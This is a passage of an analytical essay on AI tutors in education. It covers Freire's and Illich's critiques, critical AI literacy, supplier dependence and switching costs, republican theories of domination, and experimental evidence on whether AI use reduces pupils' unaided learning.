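Illich also used the word "tool" for any means to an end that people plan and engineer, including both machines and institutions such as schools and hospitals. He thought either kind could grow until it defeated its own purpose, as when a school system leaves people less confident that they can learn. He would therefore not have accepted a simple choice between blaming machines and blaming institutions.

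Illich did not oppose computers either. He recommended "a trip through computerland" to people who hated them, and he proposed "learning webs" that would put learners in touch with objects, skills and one another. In one such web, a computer would match people who wanted to discuss the same book. A chatbot that discusses the book itself does not introduce the reader to anyone. Kahn and Kellner think blogs, wikis and online forums came closer to what Illich had in mind.

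They try to combine the two men's ideas by asking schools to let students make technology as well as use it. In their example, Latino students in Los Angeles spent two years making a free online game about the history of El Salvador. This would have addressed Freire's complaint about software that only a small group can alter. But even skilled students cannot train a leading AI model in a school computer room, so they would have to build on a model somebody else had made.

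### AI tutors as automated banking

Several recent writers see the chatbot as a faster, cheaper version of Freire's banking teacher. Vancell calls this "Banking Model 2.0" in *What Would Paulo Freire Think of Generative AI?* Chatbots give polished, confident answers, so students may accept them without doing the slow, uncertain work of inquiry. A student who has a chatbot write an essay also loses practice in building an argument. Vancell considers this a political loss, because people who let a machine do their critical thinking cannot develop critical consciousness. The firms that own the machine gain as users become more dependent on it.

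Freire's banking model only partly describes learning from a chatbot. In his list of paired roles, the teacher picks the content and the students listen meekly. A pupil using a chatbot picks the question, interrupts, and can ask for a simpler answer or an argument for the other side. The part of Freire's list that fits best is the students' illusion of acting. A student who asks for an essay on climate change and specifies its tone, length and conclusion has made several choices and may feel like its author, though she has worked out none of the reasoning. Vancell similarly warns that students may become managers of AI output.

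Teachers can end up in the same position. McInnes (2026), in *Surveillance, Tyranny, and Technocratic Colonialism*, uses Freire to examine universities where staff design courses with AI. McInnes worries that lecturers will come to depend on AI to judge what counts as knowledge, and that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander knowledge will stay at the margins because Western models treat their own categories as universal. The article cites an Australian survey in which 70.8% of university staff had used generative AI for work. Of these, 72.3% said it made them more productive, and only 10% of staff raised ethical concerns. These figures show that use is widespread, but not that lecturers have lost the ability to plan a course themselves.

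In *A Freirean Reckoning with AI and Capitalism*, Karalis Noel and Liang (2026) put more of the blame on schools. They argue that schools had already organised learning around forty-minute periods, test scores and pacing guides, and that AI fits this system because it quickly produces what schools reward. A student can submit an eloquent, well-sourced essay that contains almost none of her own questions. Their argument implies that banning chatbots would leave the main problem in place, since schools would still reward the appearance of learning.

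I find this persuasive about homework that a chatbot can do for a student, but the article gives little evidence for its wider claims. It says that "recent studies" of AI-supported tutoring show that feedback favours surface correctness over struggle with ideas. For this it cites two articles on distance education from 2011 and 2014, long before generative AI reached classrooms. Its other examples involve unnamed instructors and platforms.

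*The Mechanical Yes-Man* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the French philosopher Jacques Rancière. Rancière wrote about Joseph Jacotot, a nineteenth-century teacher who spoke no Dutch but whose Dutch-speaking students learned French from a bilingual book. He concluded that explanation can do harm because it teaches students that they cannot understand without an explainer. A chatbot can explain anything whenever a student asks. This argument is closer to Illich's than to Freire's, and it conflicts with evidence that novices learn well from worked examples. The paper's title also suggests a different danger, since a yes-man agrees with the student while Rancière's explainer corrects her, and the remedy for one problem could make the other worse.

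The most complete rejection of AI is Beetham's essay *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education*, which denies there is any sensible middle position. Beetham argues that a scholarly community lets people question its methods and take part in its work, whereas AI firms offer answers that people can subscribe to but cannot debate or help to make. Beetham adds that professions put their knowledge into these systems and then have to lease it back. The essay also criticises the small warning that AI may be wrong, arguing that it teaches students not to care whether a statement is true.

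Beetham wrote that models were making more errors and that greater scale would not help much, but models have since improved a great deal. The essay's objection about leasing knowledge does not depend on the models being bad, because a profession would find it harder to give up an excellent system than a poor one. Better models weaken the other Freirean criticisms where those rely on models fabricating facts, but they don't address Freire's complaint that students take no part in producing what they learn.

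None of these five works reports an experiment or a new survey of learners. Vancell and McInnes interpret existing literature, Karalis Noel and Liang offer a commentary, *The Mechanical Yes-Man* is a philosophical argument, and Beetham's piece is an opinion essay. These works can show that AI teaching would count as banking under Freire's definition, but meeting that definition doesn't establish that the teaching makes students more passive.

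### Can a chatbot take part in dialogue?

Vancell is also among the writers who think AI could help. A student might test an argument on a chatbot before class, find the argument's weak points, and arrive better prepared to speak. A language learner could practise an awkward conversation in private. Vancell calls this a "rehearsal space" for dialogue but insists that the real discussion take place among people, because dialogue in Freire's sense requires each side to recognise the other's freedom and dignity.

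That requirement excludes chatbots by definition, and Freire would probably have agreed with it. A teacher would still need to find out whether rehearsing with a chatbot helps students. Shy students might speak more after practising, or they might read out the chatbot's best points and have nothing to add when a classmate objects. A teacher could test this by having half a class prepare with a chatbot and half with a classmate, then counting how often each group answered objections they hadn't prepared for. If the chatbot group did worse, the rehearsal would have replaced practice the students needed.

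A chatbot's faults can also be teaching material. Vancell describes work by Melissa Warr in which students look for social assumptions in AI answers and discuss where those assumptions come from. The answers then serve the same purpose as the pictures in a culture circle. But the exercise needs a class and a teacher, which a student using a chatbot alone doesn't have.

*Why AI will not Democratize Education*, which draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, suggests other uses for AI, including simulations and exposure to different worldviews. It objects that commercial products mostly help individuals master a curriculum, whereas Dewey wanted pupils to learn by communicating and working together. A class could use AI to simulate a town's water shortage, for example, and argue over who should get less water. The same system could instead give each pupil a private lesson on water shortages,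 which a school could timetable and grade more easily.

### Critical AI literacy

The most common remedy is to teach people to question AI. *AI Literacy* looks at four official frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four teach people to operate AI, check its output and use it responsibly. The article objects that this trains careful consumers, who learn to judge an answer without asking who decided how the system would answer, and so learn, in Freire's terms, to adapt to the world.

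It proposes three kinds of learning instead. "Contextual use" means knowing what one wants from a system and how its design affects the answer. "Critical interrogation" includes "counter-prompting", in which a student asks for the dominant view on a question, then for a dissenting view, then for perspectives missing from the training data. "Participatory governance" means learning how the public can influence AI, for instance by responding to a consultation such as the one on the European Union's AI Act, which the article says drew more than 400 responses.

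When her chatbot moves slavery down its list of causes, the history pupil could use counter-prompting and ask for the strongest case that slavery was the main cause. An accurate answer would expose the change. But a supplier that had slanted the first answer could slant this one too, and a language model cannot simply look up what its training data left out. She would do better to compare the answer with a textbook or a historian's article, but for that she needs to know that they exist and be able to read them.

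Vancell, like Karalis Noel and Liang, suggests exercises that require more of the student. She might mark where an AI essay oversimplifies, verify its claims, or compare it with her own drafts and explain the differences. Vancell also wants students to watch whether their use of AI is building a skill or replacing it. This is sensible but hard to do, because an essay looks equally finished either way.

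A course in critical AI literacy can become banking education. Suppose a teacher tells the class that AI reflects the interests of its owners, and the exam awards marks for identifying an example. Students will find examples whether they have seen how the system works or only learned what the teacher wants to hear. By Freire's standard, the teaching has failed if students merely recite a criticism, even a correct one. A better exam would include some accurate, balanced AI answers and give credit to students who defended them.

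Official courses may train compliance more directly, by presenting the arrival of AI as settled and leaving students to decide only how to use it well. McInnes makes this complaint about university guidelines, which often state ethical principles with no way to enforce them and so can make adoption look responsible. *AI Literacy* goes further and says that the omissions in literacy curricula reflect the interests of the institutions that write them, which it says are typically the ones that create AI systems. Its own sample does not support this last claim, since it includes a labour department and UNESCO, which are not AI developers. Some of the frameworks are also more ambitious than the criticism suggests. Penn State's covers equity, labour and democracy, and in the European one, learners are meant to become "ethical stewards" of AI.

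Knowing how to respond to a consultation also doesn't give people the power to decide its result. A school could teach all three parts well and still have only one supplier and no practical way to leave it. *AI Literacy* acknowledges that educators have not yet turned its framework into concrete teaching or assessed whether it works.

### Freirean design

*Information Access of the Oppressed* focuses on changing the tools. It compares the people who build search engines and chatbots to Freire's teachers, and their users to his students. A user here is anyone who must ask permission before changing the system, even an expert programmer.

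In participatory design, which grew out of Scandinavian projects of the 1960s and 1970s, users help to plan a system, but professionals usually decide who takes part and which suggestions to accept. The article quotes a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" through I, you, he and we, and ends with "they profit".

In "Freirean design", the original designers would deliberately leave the system unfinished, giving communities the power to build and alter it themselves. For example, teachers and residents in the history pupil's town might build a search tool for local records of slavery. A group in another state could combine it with its own collection without permission, though the town could withdraw its part. Volunteers from poor communities might need payment, since otherwise the project would depend on their free labour.

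The article sets out eight problems for anyone who wants to build such a platform:

- letting communities change it on equal terms
- governing it democratically
- enforcing its rules
- supporting tools that teach without indoctrinating
- preventing authoritarian governments or firms from taking it over
- keeping it available when a government tries to block it
- paying for it and protecting the people who work on it
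- stopping companies from taking its work and giving nothing back

Some of these aims conflict. A platform has to remove images of child abuse quickly, but a censor could use the same tools. Freedom to build can also burden people who just want an answer. In 2022, many people who left Twitter for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, felt unequipped to choose a server. According to the article, independent groups would probably coordinate better than a central team could, but it is hard to predict how this would scale before anyone has tried it.

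Freirean design is partly meant to stop technologists from casting themselves as liberators who must rescue everybody else from technology. The article takes this aim from Freire's criticism of sympathetic members of the elite who "talk about the people, but they do not trust them". Its remedy is to hand over control. Even so, technologists wrote the eight problems and committed the platform in advance to emancipation. If most people in the history pupil's town wanted a tool that played down slavery, that commitment would require refusing them, and somebody would need the authority to do so. The article recognises that oppressors could use the same freedom to build, but leaves how to decide such cases fairly as one of its open problems.

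Freire had the same difficulty with learners who rejected his pictures. A more modest version of Freirean design would let the town build its tool but make sure pupils could also find competing ones. The article questions that kind of balance because it may treat oppressive and emancipatory views as equals, but a pupil who meets both versions of the war can at least see that they disagree.

### Tutors that pose problems and then withdraw

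Freire's writing also suggests a tutor that poses problems. When the pupil asks why the Civil War began, it might show her an extract from South Carolina's 1860 declaration of secession, which complains at length about northern hostility to slavery, and one from Jefferson Davis's 1881 memoir, which denies that slavery caused the war. The tutor would ask what had changed between the two dates and why Davis might have wanted to tell the story differently. It would supply facts she lacked, then have her compare her answer with a classmate's.

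Prieto and Dimitriadis (2026), in *An emancipatory vision for designing (generative) AI for learner flourishing*, suggest how such a tutor could avoid becoming necessary. They do not build on Freire, but their proposals fit his aims. The tutor should give just enough help and reduce it as the pupil improves, much as a psychotherapist hopes a client will eventually stop coming. It should direct pupils away from the screen and towards other people, and it should not pretend to be a person. It should also work with other systems, so a school can move its material elsewhere.

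Prieto and Dimitriadis recommend small open models that a school can run on its own machines. This would make the school less dependent on a distant supplier, but whoever trained the model still made many choices that the school cannot undo, as they acknowledge. They are less convincing when they suggest that agency is roughly zero-sum, so that a more capable machine leaves its user with less. Software that reads books aloud, for example, lets a blind student do more without her teacher.

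A tutor that gradually withdraws its help also needs someone willing to pay for it. A firm that earns money each month a pupil subscribes has little reason to help her leave. A school or ministry could write into its contract that the tutor must reduce its help over time, but it would need a way to check that this happens. Prieto and Dimitriadis want researchers to try a minimal version in real classrooms, measure immediate and delayed effects, and see how pupils and teachers adapt it before using it more widely. They describe their vision as still embryonic and report no trial of it.

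Even a tutor that pupils outgrow could influence what they believe. In the Civil War lesson, someone chose those two documents and left out thousands of others. If a supplier wanted pupils to think slavery was a minor cause, it could have the tutor ask about tariffs and states' rights, with carefully selected documents for each. A pupil would do all the reasoning herself, and she might defend her conclusion more firmly than one the tutor had given her.

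## When dependence gives one party power over another

Schools need electricity, and most can get it through only one set of wires. But in most rich countries, the company that owns the wires cannot double the price for a school whose head teacher criticises it, because a regulator would step in. Dependence on a seller is therefore not enough to give the seller power over a school. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have each identified some of the other conditions required.

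### Emerson's equation

The American sociologist Richard Emerson thought it meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome. He set this equal to B's dependence on A:

Power of A over B = Dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things A helps it get, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere. The difficulty of switching matters too, so a rival product that takes two years to install is barely an alternative. Emerson left the exact relationship between these variables to be settled by experiments. A school can't use his equation to calculate its dependence, but it can use it to see which changes would strengthen or weaken its position.

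Suppliers also need customers, so the same equation applies in the other direction. Suppose a district of 50,000 pupils uses an AI tutor in every lesson, and the firm that makes it serves 20 million pupils. Losing the tutor would disrupt the whole district, but the firm would lose only 0.25% of its pupils if the district left. Emerson called this kind of difference in power a "power advantage".

He illustrated how such an advantage can arise with an example of two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves in nearby and befriends one of them. The child with two friends now has a choice of playmates and gradually starts to get her way with her original friend, though nobody planned it. A district can lose bargaining power in the same way when its supplier signs up other districts, even if the district's own contract stays the same.

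Emerson expected the weaker party to look for a way out, and his definition of dependence implies four. A school could try any of them:

1. It can want the product less, for example by deciding that it does not need every essay marked overnight.
2. It can find other sources, such as a second supplier, an open-weight model on its own machines, or teachers who can run the course without AI.
3. It can make the supplier want the school more. Emerson had in mind giving the stronger party status, which often costs little. A famous school could let the firm use its name in advertising.
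4. It can leave the supplier with fewer alternatives by joining other schools and negotiating as one buyer, much as workers do in a union.

An ordinary school has little status to offer a provider, and it would lose something useful by giving up the service. Its better options are usually to keep other sources available and to buy jointly with other schools.

Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that complying hurts less, though the imbalance remains. If a new version of the tutor drops exercises with original documents, for example, the history department may come to think those exercises were old-fashioned. The department stops complaining, but the supplier can make further changes just as easily. A school's satisfaction with its supplier is therefore weak evidence that the school could leave.

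### What it costs to leave

Economists describe part of this dependence as switching costs. Klemperer (2004), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that these arise whenever buyers make an investment specific to one seller that they would have to repeat with another. For a school, such investments include training teachers, building lessons inside a product, and storing pupils' records there.

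Take an invented district with 50,000 pupils and a three-year contract to renew. Moving to an equally good rival would cost it $3 million: $1.4 million to rebuild lessons, $1 million to transfer records, and $600,000 to retrain teachers. Spread over the contract, that comes to:

$3,000,000 ÷ (50,000 pupils × 3 years) = $20 per pupil per year

The current supplier can charge up to $20 more than the rival before the district would save money by moving. At $20 more, staying costs the district an extra $3 million, which equals the cost of moving. Interest raises the limit slightly because later payments count for less. At 5% a year, with payment at the start of each year, the limit is about $21.

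The Tuck School of Business applies the same reasoning to a telephone customer who would have to spend $100 to change carriers. The carrier can charge that customer up to $99 extra in total, measured in today's money, if it can set different prices for different customers. A supplier that negotiates with each district separately can set prices this way.

The limit falls quickly if the district can easily move its work to another supplier. If transferring records cost almost nothing, the limit would drop from $20 to about $13. If the district could move its lessons cheaply too, only the cost of retraining would remain, and the supplier could charge just $4 more than its rival.

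A rival might also pay the district's moving costs to win the contract. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, model this with internet providers. Many identical firms compete, and each gives new customers a one-off discount equal to their switching cost, s. The firm earns this back through a permanent mark-up on its costs. If r is the interest rate, the mark-up in each period is:

s × r ÷ (1 + r)

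In the invented district, s is $60 per pupil, so at 5% interest the mark-up would be about $2.86 per pupil a year. The district would pay this indefinitely, but the discount would have compensated it in advance.

According to Klemperer, switching costs raise firms' profits and make society worse off in most models, partly because firms would rather charge existing customers more than compete for new ones. He found little convincing evidence from real markets, though limited laboratory evidence agreed with the models. School districts have a further problem because the board that benefits from a cheap first contract may have left office by the time the price goes up.

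Switching costs also keep new suppliers out. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 9*, which summarises a book by Shapiro and Varian, notes that small costs per customer can add up to a large barrier in a mass market. A newcomer that covered a $60 switching cost for each of a million pupils would spend $60 million, on top of its own costs of taking them on. Established firms sometimes raise the barrier deliberately. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other firms' blades would not fit.

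A supplier can also use its advantage for something other than money, such as keeping more data about pupils or changing what the tutor teaches about the Civil War. A district that looked only at its budget would accept this if it valued the harm at less than $3 million over the contract. In Emerson's terms, the switching cost measures how much of the district's resistance the supplier can overcome.

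Control over content is harder for a school board to resist than a price rise. The board sees every bill, but it may never notice that the AI's answers have changed. It also has less reason to switch providers over content, because it would have to pay for the switch while pupils bear most of the harm.

### Losing the ability to do without

All of this assumes that a school chooses among AI products. Ivan Illich was more worried about people losing the option to do without a type of product altogether, which he called a radical monopoly in *Tools for Conviviality*. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, it would have an ordinary monopoly, because thirsty people could still drink water. The monopoly would become radical only if people could no longer satisfy their thirst without a Coke. Illich argued that cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles because they had made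 it nearly impossible to walk or cycle there, whether people drove Fords or Chevrolets.

Illich's account of burial in Mexico shows how this can happen. A generation before he wrote, families did nearly everything for their dead except dig the grave and give the blessing, which they left to a gravedigger and a priest. The first funeral homes struggled to find customers because people still knew how to bury their dead. In the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began to sell complete funeral packages. By the time Illich wrote, legislators were making undertakers' services compulsory.

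Something similar could happen in schools if children learned only with AI, examiners assumed pupils would have it, and the teachers who could teach without it retired. Twenty firms might compete to supply the AI, leaving each with little power over any school. But the schools would have no defence if all the firms raised their prices together.

Suppose the invented district has replaced 100 teachers, who cost $80,000 a year each, with AI. It saves $8 million a year, or $160 per pupil, before paying for the AI. The suppliers together cannot charge more than about $160 per pupil for the same work while the district can still rehire those teachers, but that limit disappears once it can't.

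Better products can strengthen a radical monopoly. Illich thought campaigns for safer cars would make people happier to depend on cars and leave even less room for those who wanted to walk. If he was right, competition among AI tutors could protect schools from any one firm while making it harder to teach without AI.

Illich reported that the share of one-family homes in Massachusetts built by their owners fell from 32% in 1945 to 11% in 1970, although tools and materials had improved. He blamed unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets. But incomes also rose substantially in those years, and many families may have preferred to pay a builder. Illich thought people needed protection from radical monopoly even when most were content with professionals' services, so it is hard to tell when he would accept that people had made a good exchange by relying on professionals.

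One test of whether dependence gives a supplier power is whether people need the lost skill to judge the product. Someone who cannot make shoes can still tell when a pair pinches, but a pupil who cannot study history without a chatbot may be unable to tell whether its history is any good. Experiments are needed to show whether AI causes such losses.

### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that customers are less free when a supplier has all these advantages, even if it never uses them. He belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Roman republicans held that a slave with a kind master was still a slave, because everything the slave did depended on the master's continuing goodwill.

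Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares freedom to a set of open doors. A doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will has "standby" control even over people who walk straight through. Pettit calls this domination, and his modern examples include an employee whose boss can legally fire anyone at any time. The employee may keep the job for forty years, but only because the boss allows it.

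Pettit lists three ways to interfere with a choice, and the supplier of an AI tutor can use all of them. For example, it can remove an option by having the tutor refuse to discuss a document, penalize an option by charging extra for certain material, or misrepresent an option by having the tutor describe a sound historical argument as abandoned by scholars.

Unused power can also change how people behave. A superintendent whose contract is up for renewal might avoid criticising the supplier at a public meeting, though nobody has threatened anything. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", under which free people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Whether the superintendent has good reason depends on whether they could change suppliers cheaply, not on how nervous they feel.

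Critics object that, under this definition, domination is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the examples of strong people who could overpower weaker ones and carers who could harm the people they look after. Marilyn Friedman would therefore count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Corey Katz imagines that Columbus had sailed around the Americas without landing. Europeans would have had the power to destroy the societies there, but few people would call that European domination.

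The usual reply is that domination depends on what people can do without risking punishment, not on what is physically possible. A carer who would go to prison for hurting a patient has much less power over that patient than a carer nobody would punish. This answers the objection about carers fairly well. But the Columbus example still shows that using power does far more damage than just having it, so a school has more reason to worry about a supplier that has already rewritten lessons than about one that could but hasn't.

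Pettit holds that only outside checks reduce domination, so a supplier's own promise to behave well does not count. Frank Lovett, another republican philosopher, argued in his earlier work that published and reliably enforced rules can reduce domination even when the powerful write them to suit themselves. A contract that required the supplier to announce every change to its history lessons would help a district, even if the supplier's lawyers drafted it, but not much if the supplier could also rewrite the contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the American South's segregation laws limited what individual white people could do but left white people as a group in charge of the rules.

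Outside bodies that can check a powerful party hold power themselves. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that citizens strong enough to resist their government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. Similarly, an education ministry that can overrule an AI supplier could order changes to lessons itself. If Simpson is right, nobody can escape domination completely. But domination comes in degrees, and a school is safer if the ministry, the courts and the supplier can each block the others.

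### Four conditions, and some familiar tools

Dependence gives a supplier serious power over learners or schools when four things are true:

1. They need what it provides.
2. They have no good substitute, counting the cost of moving to one.
3. The supplier can change the price, terms or content at its own discretion.
4. Nobody outside can reliably stop or punish it.

Emerson defined dependence as a combination of need and poor substitutes. Discretion and weak checks come from Pettit's 1996 definition of domination, which *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies to algorithms. Someone who dominates another can interfere "with impunity and at will". The school has a strong need for electricity and no good substitute, but the electricity company does not dominate it because a regulator checks the company from outside.

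A check on power works only if people are ready to use it. Emerson describes a university dean who can make a professor hand in grades on time. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the rest of the faculty would take the professor's side, and both of them know it. A thousand school districts that could boycott a supplier but have never worked together offer much less protection, because none can count on the others to join.

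Schools and pupils have long relied on other tools without falling into their makers' power:

| Tool | Need | Substitutes | What the provider can change at will | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public library | Moderate | Bookshops, other libraries, the web | Which books it stocks, but not their text | Elected boards, courts, readers |
| Printed textbook | Strong in an exam course | Other books, teachers' notes | Nothing in copies already sold | School boards, teachers |
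| Basic calculator | Strong for long sums | Many interchangeable makes | Nothing after the sale | Anyone with a pencil |
| Search engine | Strong | Rivals a few seconds away | The ranking, at any time | Competition authorities, usually slowly |

Even these tools have sometimes given someone power. In the early twentieth century, the United Daughters of the Confederacy urged southern schools to reject any textbook that said the South had fought to keep its slaves. The officials who chose textbooks could decide what a whole state's children read, although publishers could not alter a book once it was in a classroom. Texas Instruments has gained a narrower kind of power from graphing calculators. American teachers and textbooks have relied on its models for so long that it can charge a good deal for old technology. But it could not get away with selling a calculator that gave 54 for seven times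 eight, because users would soon notice.

Search engines come closest to meeting all four conditions. Google can change its rankings at any time. In 2024 an American court found that it had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, even though users could switch in seconds. Hamilton adds that avoiding Google's data collection altogether would mean giving up email and online documents that many people need for work. But a reader who distrusts the ranking can still go directly to a site.

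Leaving may not fully protect a family even when it is easy. Hamilton points out that people who quit social media still live under politicians and laws that the remaining users helped choose. Similarly, parents who taught their daughter history from books would protect her from a slanted AI tutor, but she would still grow up among voters who had learned from that tutor.

An AI tutor can fall anywhere in this range. A school that keeps its textbooks, can export its records, and has tried a second tutor is in much the same position as a school that buys calculators. The pupil who learned all her history from one chatbot is much worse off because all four conditions hold for her. Her school board could complain, but only after somebody noticed that the answer had changed.

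## Does AI leave learners less able to do without it?

The pupil who learned all her history from one chatbot could no longer prepare for an exam without it. Dozens of experiments offer evidence on whether real pupils end up like her. Pupils often learn less when they let AI do their work, but sometimes learn more when they have it explain things. Few of the experiments last long enough to show whether pupils come to depend on AI.

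### Why the test has to be unaided

Teachers could once tell from homework roughly what a pupil knew. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026) notes that homework scores used to predict exam results, which made sense when pupils did their own homework. If a chatbot writes the homework, a higher score mostly reflects the chatbot's ability and doesn't show whether the pupil learned more than before, less, or nothing.

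Researchers test how well learners who have used AI perform without it, and compare them with a control group of similar learners who studied the same material without AI. Ideally, researchers assign learners to the groups at random, because pupils who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) had 14 students use ChatGPT as a "thinking partner" during a semester of statistics. Their statistics scores rose, as most students' would in a statistics course. Their scores on a standard test of critical thinking did not change, but the study had no control group, so we can't tell whether these scores would have risen or fallen without ChatGPT.

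Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a pupil from the middle of a large group to ahead of about 58% of it.

### Turkish pupils and American programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, over four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints that teachers had helped to write, without revealing the answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. Everyone then took a test without help.

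Pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% lower on the test. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems than the control group but did about as well on the test. The safeguards largely removed the harm, but pupils learned no more with the tutor than with the textbook. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought the tutor had more than doubled what pupils could do.

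Working professionals can show the same effect. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and this group scored 17% lower than the control group on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. The AI group had not finished the tasks significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap in scores was largest in debugging, probably because the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them.

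Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
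| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The top score comes from two people, and all the participants chose their own approach. Programmers who like to understand things may ask more questions and also learn more without AI.

An earlier study, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found that beginners who had learned with an AI code generator did no worse than other beginners when they later worked without it.

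### Trials that found gains

In a 2024 World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary pupils attended after-school English sessions for six weeks, using Microsoft Copilot with a teacher's guidance. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 higher on English alone. The control group had no extra lessons, so the trial shows only that AI sessions with a teacher are better than no sessions. Six weeks of extra English with the teacher alone might also have helped.

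A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone used a stricter comparison. According to a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, teachers used Google's Guided Learning tool in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The 1,423 pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set. Pupils with the tool gained 0.258 standard deviations more than pupils who had ordinary lessons.

Even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI for this scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though with so few students, chance could more easily explain the smaller gap.

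These students had little reason to finish early, and both groups spent about the same time learning. The AI group shifted some of that time from writing to reading and searching. A pupil doing homework can stop once the chatbot has produced an answer, so the Middlebury College result may not apply to homework. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

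### The longest studies

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) studied 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county, with up to 30 months of data on each. Hardly any of them used generative AI in 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025, though nobody had assigned it to them. The researchers compared how each pupil's scores changed after the pupil started using AI with changes among pupils who never started. The two groups had been almost identical beforehand.

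After six months, the AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, scores fell by 18% on the college entrance exam and 24% on the high school entrance exam.

About 81% of the AI users finished their homework much faster than the fastest pupils who did not use AI, which suggests they had the AI do it. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little.

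Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the group to the bottom tenth. The figure is this large partly because it is based on averages over seven to nine subjects, which vary less than scores in one subject. Measured against the spread in a single subject, the fall is about half that size, which is still very large by the standards of education research.

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes points out that some other event could have caused both the AI use and the lower scores. For example, a pupil whose parents leave to work in another city might turn to AI and also study less. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI had a comparable fall in scores within six months, which makes it hard to blame family troubles for most of the effect. But pupils reported for themselves when they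 had started using AI. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their AI tools first, but the researchers could not see whether they did. The study also covers only one county. Until somebody repeats it elsewhere, I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

American data point the same way, without relying on pupils' own reports of their AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of answers on a commercial maths platform. It compared word problems with problems based on graphs, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out, pupils spent less time practising word problems. On supervised tests, their odds of getting word problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A pupil who would otherwise have got 70% right would now get about 64%.

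AI can also do harm without writing students' homework. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and use of the university's online course system by 0.90. The tutor may have drawn students away from materials that taught them more. But only 30 instructors took part, and final grades measure unaided skill less directly than an exam does because they often include homework or participation.

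*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares this trial with another by the same researcher, which found tentative evidence that a little maths practice with AI might help struggling middle-school pupils.

### The Stanford review

Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the November review by Walker and colleagues, draws on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 met the reviewers' standard for testing cause and effect. Many of the others described how people use AI, and some reported experiments that the reviewers considered too weak. An AI model did much of the first screening, so it may have excluded some good studies.

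The reviewers concluded that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when it produced work for them, but neither use consistently improved learning. In the largest American school trial they cover, 6,997 pupils practised maths on a computer, some with an AI tutor. The tutor slowed down the pupils who had it and did not improve their overall results on a later test. In a Brazilian trial, 85 undergraduates prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others, but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

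Most of the newer studies involve university students rather than schoolchildren, and the review found no good evidence on whether gains from AI last. AI could still have an effect despite the lack of a consistent benefit, because it may help learners in some settings and harm them in others.

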